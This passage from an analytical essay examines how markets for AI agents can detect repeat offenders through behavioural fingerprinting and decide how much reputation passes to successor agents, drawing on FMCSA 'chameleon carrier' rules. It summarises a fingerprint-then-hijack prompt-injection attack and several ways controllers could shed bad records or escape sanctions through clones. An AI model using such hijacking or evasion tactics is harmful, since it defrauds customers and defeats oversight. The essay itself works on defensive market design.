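A market doesn't have to ban every agent it flags. Suppose the market in the running example has one known offender, holds test conversations with each newcomer before its first sale, and achieves White and colleagues' error rates. It could let unflagged newcomers trade normally at once and require flagged ones to go through nine rounds of dues first.

A seller who cheats gets 50 today. His next name has a 76.1% chance of being flagged. A flagged name is worth 39 to him and an unflagged one 100, so the average is about 53, or 48 in today's terms. Cheating therefore brings him 98 in total, and honesty brings him 100. An honest newcomer's prospects average more than 95, compared with 53 if everybody has to pay six rounds of dues.

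This works even though most flags are false, because deterrence depends on how often the test catches the cheat. A wrongly flagged newcomer still has prospects worth 39, whereas a ban would leave her with nothing.

However, if disguises reduce the detection rate below about 44%, the seller gains by cheating even if the market bans flagged names for good. And if the market compares every newcomer with 20 old records, about 78% of honest newcomers will have to pay dues, so the market should compare newcomers only with offenders they could plausibly be, such as those who sold the same service and vanished shortly before the newcomer appeared.

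### Wrongful matches and privacy

The researchers who build these tests warn against treating a result as proof. Wang and colleagues write that a rejection in their test shows a difference in behaviour but doesn't prove misconduct. Modarres and colleagues say their method shouldn't be the only basis for decisions about individuals. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* recommends fixing the threshold for a match before looking at new cases, testing it on data kept aside, and reporting uninformative measurements as uninformative instead of counting them as differences.

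A market that acts on matches also needs to let the accused respond. An honest controller would struggle to prove that her agent isn't somebody else's, since she may be using the same model and instructions as the banned agent. But if an issuer has checked her identity, it can confirm that she is not the person behind the banned name without telling the market who she is. The market could then ask for that confirmation when it finds a match. This would be hardest on controllers who have good reasons not to identify themselves to anyone.

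Recognising an agent can also link pseudonyms that its owner wants to keep separate. Friedman and Resnick's seller of sex toys and children's toys could use a different name for each. If she runs the same agent under both names, anyone who chats with the two agents may be able to link them. White and colleagues warn that unusual personal instructions could identify the people behind them. They want investigators to test only commercial services and suspected criminal networks, to remove personal details before storing conversations, and to stop if an agent starts to reveal someone's private history. No technical barrier enforces these limits, because the method needs only ordinary conversation.

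Fingerprinting can also help attackers. Pasquini and colleagues demonstrated an attack that identifies the model behind an application and then designs hidden instructions to hijack that model. A market that published the model behind every agent would help customers choose, but attackers would no longer need to identify the model themselves.

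## Records that pass to copies and successors

When a market links a new agent to an old one, through a fingerprint, a wallet or the controller's own declaration, it has to decide how much of the old agent's record to pass on. A controller can shed complaints by releasing a new version if none of the record passes on, but gets little credit for repairing a faulty agent if all of it does.

### What shedding a record is worth

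Suppose an agent has done 60 jobs well and 40 badly. Its controller replaces it with a successor, which then completes 20 jobs without a fault. A market that passes on half the record would start the successor with 30 good outcomes and 20 bad ones. Adding its own 20 jobs brings the successor's record to 50 good outcomes and 20 bad.

A common way to turn such counts into an expected reliability is to add one good and one bad outcome. Statisticians call this starting from a uniform prior, because it assumes at the outset that every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The successor's expected reliability is then

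(50 + 1) / (70 + 2) ≈ 0.71.

A newcomer with no known parent and the same 20 clean jobs scores 21/22, or about 0.95. If a good job is worth $100 to a customer and a bad one is worth nothing, she would pay up to $95 for the newcomer's work and $71 for the successor's. Hiding the link to the parent is worth about $25 a job to the controller. The successor would need 410 clean jobs to reach the score that an unlinked newcomer has after 20.

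Before its first job, the successor scores 0.60 with the link and 0.50 without it, because the formula assigns a stranger a 50% chance of failing. After one clean job, it scores higher without the link. A market could remove the reason to hide the link by starting every unlinked name with 30 good and 20 bad outcomes, but honest newcomers would then carry complaints about someone else's work, which is another form of dues.

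Halving the record at every step also lets the controller shed most of it. If he releases five successors in a row and gives the first four no work, the original 100 outcomes shrink to about three, and the fifth successor scores 0.91 after 20 clean jobs. The discount should therefore depend on how much the agent has changed, measured for example by how often the old and new versions make different decisions on the same test requests, and an identical copy should carry the whole record.

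### Which links should count

Ideally, a complaint would follow whatever caused it.

| What the two agents share | Complaints that should pass on | Complaints that shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| The same weights | Mistakes the model tends to make under any instructions, such as recommending software that doesn't exist | Thefts that another controller arranged |
| Weights trained further from the parent's | The same mistakes, with less weight the more the training changed the model | Faults that the training has removed |
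| The same controller | Theft, undelivered work and broken promises, whichever model the agent ran | Mistakes of a model the controller has dropped |
| The same memory | Leaks of customers' data, and errors caused by false notes | Errors caused by notes that the controller has since corrected |

Customers rarely know the cause, though. Kalu and colleagues face a similar problem in rating contributors to open-source software, because a contributor's projects may have unsafe settings that somebody else chose. They would count such settings against a contributor only if he controlled them. They also allow a rating to cover a person, an agent, or an agent and its operator together. A market could record an unexplained complaint against the agent and operator together and wait for more evidence. If the same model then works well for nine other operators, the operator named in the complaint is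 probably at fault.

The market also has to decide whether complaints about a model count against its parent, its offspring or both. A complaint about a parent model is evidence about the models that others make from it. But if complaints about those models also counted against the parent, anyone could ruin an open model's record by downloading it and cheating with it. When the same controller runs both parent and offspring, complaints about either should count against both. Otherwise the controller could cheat through a disposable offspring while the parent keeps its good record.

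### Good records and bad ones

Good and bad outcomes should pass on equally if the record is meant to predict how a successor will behave. If only the parent's 60 good outcomes passed on, the successor in the example would score 0.99 after its 20 clean jobs, although its parent failed two jobs in five. This can happen when controllers choose which links to declare. If the bad outcomes passed on in full and the good ones at half weight, the successor would score 0.55, below its parent's 0.60, despite its own clean record.

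Deterrence is a reason to pass on less of a good record, because customers entrust more money to an agent that has one, and forking can multiply that trust. If an agent with 95 good outcomes has ten forks and each inherits half of them, the forks together hold 475 good outcomes, five times as many as the agent earned. A market could let every fork use the full record as evidence of its skill, but make all of them share one limit on the money they hold for customers. Bad outcomes need no such limit, since a controller gains nothing by multiplying them.

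An attacker can also build a good record in order to abuse it later. Kalu and colleagues describe how a contributor to XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, earned trust through harmless work and became a co-maintainer. He then planted a backdoor, which was discovered in March 2024. The harmless work took time and effort, and it earned trust for only one identity. If good records passed freely to new agents, an attacker could do that work once and use the record for many trusted agents.

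### Probation and inherited standing for AI agents

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* outlines ways to stop agents from escaping sanctions by cloning themselves. In its *individualist* design, each agent is accountable for itself, and its lineage may matter little. An agent counts as new if it starts from default settings, carries over no stored state and has its own keys. A controller with a bad record could easily create such an agent, so the paper suggests either barring sanctioned operators from creating new agents or letting them do so only on probation.

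In its *relational* design, an agent's standing comes from its relationships with creators, supervisors and colleagues. New agents inherit the collective reputation of their creators, and a blockchain could permanently record who created each agent. An agent may be unable to join a sanctioned lineage or work under a sanctioned supervisor. A sanctioned agent's offspring could start afresh only if another organisation took it in, and that organisation would risk punishment if the offspring did harm.

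Putting known offenders on probation, like charging dues only to newcomers flagged by a fingerprint, burdens honest newcomers far less than charging dues to everybody. But probation requires knowing who runs each agent, and an offender can get someone else to pose as the operator.

Sponsorship by an organisation only helps if the sponsor has enough to lose. Suppose a sponsor has a name worth 100 and loses it if the newcomer it sponsors cheats. A controller whose three copies can steal 150 in one round could pay the sponsor 100 for the lost name and keep 50. The paper leaves open how heavily to punish sponsors and doesn't test either design.

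### Companies that leave their debts behind

Under American law, a company that buys another's assets usually doesn't take on its debts. Courts make exceptions, which lawyers call *successor liability*, most often when the buyer agreed to take on the debts, the deal was really a merger, the new company merely continues the old one, or the parties arranged the sale to cheat creditors.

The general rule protects honest buyers without hurting creditors much. If a buyer pays a fair price for a firm's trucks, the firm can use the cash to pay what it owes. The exceptions are meant for cases like that of an owner who sells his failing company's trucks to his own new company for a dollar, leaving the creditors with nothing.

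A fair price can repay the old company's creditors, but it doesn't solve the same problem for records, because the new company's customers still need to know whether they are dealing with the same managers and drivers.

### Hauliers that change their numbers

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) assigns a number to each trucking or bus company that operates across US state lines, and files the company's inspections, crashes and violations under that number. *Chameleon carrier* is the industry's term for a company that drops its number to escape this record and returns under another.

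Until 2008, a company banned by the US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration could apply again online with its old name, address and phone number, and the agency had no process for detecting this. That August, a bus crash in Sherman, Texas, killed 17 passengers. Investigators found that the operator was a new version of a company that the agency had ordered off the road two months earlier. The agency then began checking applications from bus companies, and later from household movers, against its records.

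In 2009, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, identified 20 bus companies that had registered before these checks began and were probably old companies under new names. One of the old companies had not paid a fine of about $5,000 for 11 safety violations. Its apparent successor worked from a shop in California, with the old company's brochures and business cards on the counter.

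GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) extended the search to freight carriers, which made up 98% of new applicants but were left out of FMCSA's checks. The auditors compared the names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details of companies that applied from 2005 to 2010 with those of every carrier registered since June 1974. Owners also re-register after a divorce, a death or a move, so the auditors flagged a new applicant only if the matching older company had a motive to hide, such as a history of safety violations.

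This method flagged 759 newcomers in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010, or about 1.7% of that year's applicants. Of the flagged companies, 18% were later involved in a severe crash, compared with 6% of other newcomers. Crashes involving flagged companies killed 217 people and injured 3,561 over the six years, according to GAO figures quoted in Truckinginfo's *FMCSA urged to step up effort against reincarnated carriers*.

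GAO flagged suspects without proving that each had changed its identity to evade the rules. The crash figures also compare shares of companies, without allowing for how far each one drove. Thousands of applicants leave the industry soon after applying, while a chameleon brings its trucks and customers with it, so some of the threefold gap probably arises because chameleons drive more. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that the old company's record helps predict the new one's.

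### Merging the files

In April 2012, FMCSA gave itself the power to merge the old and new companies' records. Under the rule, *Operations out of service and record consolidation proceedings (reincarnated carriers)*, officials look for "substantial continuity" between the two. They can consider 13 factors, including owners, managers, drivers, vehicles, insurance, customers and the price paid for any assets. If they find continuity and an attempt to evade the rules, they can order the new company off the road, merge the records, or both. A merger applies "for all purposes", so the rule does not discount old violations, unlike the half-weight example.

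The rule covers only safety. According to FMCSA's *Amendment to Agency Rules of Practice* (2012), which explains the rule, an association of independent drivers asked the agency to also merge records when a company re-forms to avoid paying creditors, including its drivers. FMCSA refused because it has no authority to settle payment disputes. A haulier that re-forms only to escape its debts can therefore keep a clean record.

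FMCSA also adopted GAO's recommendations. It trained more than 850 people, including auditors, to spot chameleons, began testing a version of the match-and-motive method in June 2013, and extended its checks to all new applicants in February 2016. FMCSA's *Patterns of Safety Violations by Motor Carrier Management* (2014) gave the agency new power to suspend or revoke the registration of hauliers that run several companies under common control to hide violations.

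The agency seldom used these powers. It had expected the 2012 rule to take fewer than 50 carriers a year off the road, while GAO's method had flagged more than 1,100 new carriers in 2010 alone. Mondaq's 2026 legal review *Chameleon Carriers* describes enforcement of the ban so far as "essentially nonexistent", though it expects that to change.

One reason is the number of applicants. FreightWaves' *Inside hotshot trucking's ghost fleets* (2026) reports more than 150,000 new registrations a year, far more than FMCSA can audit during a newcomer's first 18 months. A company that attracts attention can let its registration number lapse and apply for another, which gives it a clean record and another 18 months.

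FreightWaves found 32 linked carriers that together reported 38 vehicles, though inspectors had recorded 6,082 different vehicles under their numbers. Shared vehicles exposed the network, including one Ford pickup that turned up in 15 inspections under seven companies' numbers. A market for AI agents lacks such a good clue. A truck can be in only one place at a time, so it is suspicious when seven companies use the same one, but thousands of unconnected controllers can run the same model at once.

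Until May 2026, carriers could register with the government using only a name, an email address and a street address. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Launches New Anti-Fraud Registration System* (2026) describes the new registration system, Motus, which checks applicants' identity documents, scans their faces and verifies their businesses. The department says this will end the practice of cycling through numbers, but it made that claim on the day of the launch.

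Identity checks at registration may not stop people from taking over existing numbers. FreightWaves' *FMCSA Renews CMV Marking Rules as Industry Grapples With Violations and Fraud* reports that some carriers buy old numbers through Facebook groups and messaging apps, then change the contact details. The buyer also gets the number's history, much as the buyer of an agent's ERC-8004 token gets the agent's history.

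The proposed REVOKE Act would also let the transportation secretary immediately deactivate certain numbers already in use, according to FleetOwner's *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules* (2026). *Catching chameleons* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) contrasts the bill's approach to detecting repeat offenders with that of the SAFE Act.

### Less reason to repair a bad model

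A controller gains less from fixing a fault when the successor inherits the old agent's record. Suppose the agent with 60 good and 40 bad outcomes will keep failing two jobs in five unless its controller repairs it, and that a repaired successor makes no mistakes. The table shows the successor's expected reliability after 20 jobs.

| Share of the parent's record passed on | Repaired successor | Unrepaired successor | Gain from the repair |
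|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Half | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| All | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.07 |

For ordinary mistakes, a market doesn't need to pass an agent's record to its successor if it is willing to let 20 customers find out whether the repair worked. Theft is different, because a thief can do 20 jobs perfectly and steal on the next one. If an agent has stolen, its successor's early results are weak evidence of whether it will steal too, and the parent's record may be the only warning.

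A company can ask FMCSA to lift an order once it has corrected the problems that led to the order. It has to submit evidence, and officials must answer within 60 days. A market could likewise reduce the weight of old complaints once an agent passes an independent test on the kind of job it used to fail. For example, a test can show that an agent no longer recommends software that doesn't exist. Complaints about theft should keep their full weight, because such a test can't show that a controller who stole has given up stealing.

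### Buyers and users who did nothing wrong

A safety group wanted FMCSA to ignore a haulier's reasons for re-registering, since a dangerous haulier is dangerous whatever its intent. The American Trucking Associations wanted intent to count more than any other factor. FMCSA rejected both proposals. It kept intent as a requirement but said it would judge a company's stated purpose against all the evidence.

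Requiring intent to evade protects people who share a link by accident. J. J. Keller reproduces a related FMCSA rule under which carriers can count as affiliates through a "common familial relationship". Without the intent requirement, an honest carrier could suffer for a cousin's violations. Explosives manufacturers had a similar worry, because some run several commonly owned fleets that share many of the 13 factors.

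Intent is a poor test of whether an AI agent's record should pass to its successor, because a controller almost always has a respectable reason to update a model. Customers who want to know how well the successor works don't need to know that reason. It would be more practical to pass on evidence about skill regardless of intent, and to reserve penalties such as probation for controllers who concealed a link between agents or cheated.

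Users of open models need more protection than buyers of agents do. Someone who buys an agent can read its record first and pay less if the record is bad. A shop that downloads an open model can't know what the model's other users will do. If 1,000 shops use the model and one of them instructs it to cheat, complaints that counted against every copy would hurt the other 999. Developers who train open models further would also have less reason to say which model they started from, and customers would lose information that helps them judge the result.

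### Disputed parentage

Controllers will deny some links and invent others. A developer may claim descent from a well-regarded model that it never used. The market could require the parent's owner to sign before a model inherits a good record, and require anyone who alleges a link to a bad record to supply evidence. Derivation tests can help, but heavy further training can hide a model's origin.

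Some agents have several parents. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* points out that an agent may combine a base model from one company, further training by another and data from a third. If an agent inherited half of each parent's complaints, one with three parents could start with more complaints than any of them had. Dividing the weight among the parents would prevent that, but nobody has a reliable way to work out each one's share.

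Accused controllers also need a way to appeal. FMCSA must state the facts behind an order, and the company then has 15 days to object. An objection usually suspends the order until a senior official decides. If the company doesn't object, the order takes effect after 21 days and the company is treated as having admitted the facts.

Three weeks may be fast enough for a haulier, but in that time a dishonest agent could take prepayments from thousands of customers. An association of freight brokers asked FMCSA to put accused carriers on probation during a review, and the agency declined. Probation makes more sense for software. A market could let the accused agent keep working but hold its customers' payments until they have received what they paid for. If the accusation proved false, the agent would have lost only the use of the money for a while.
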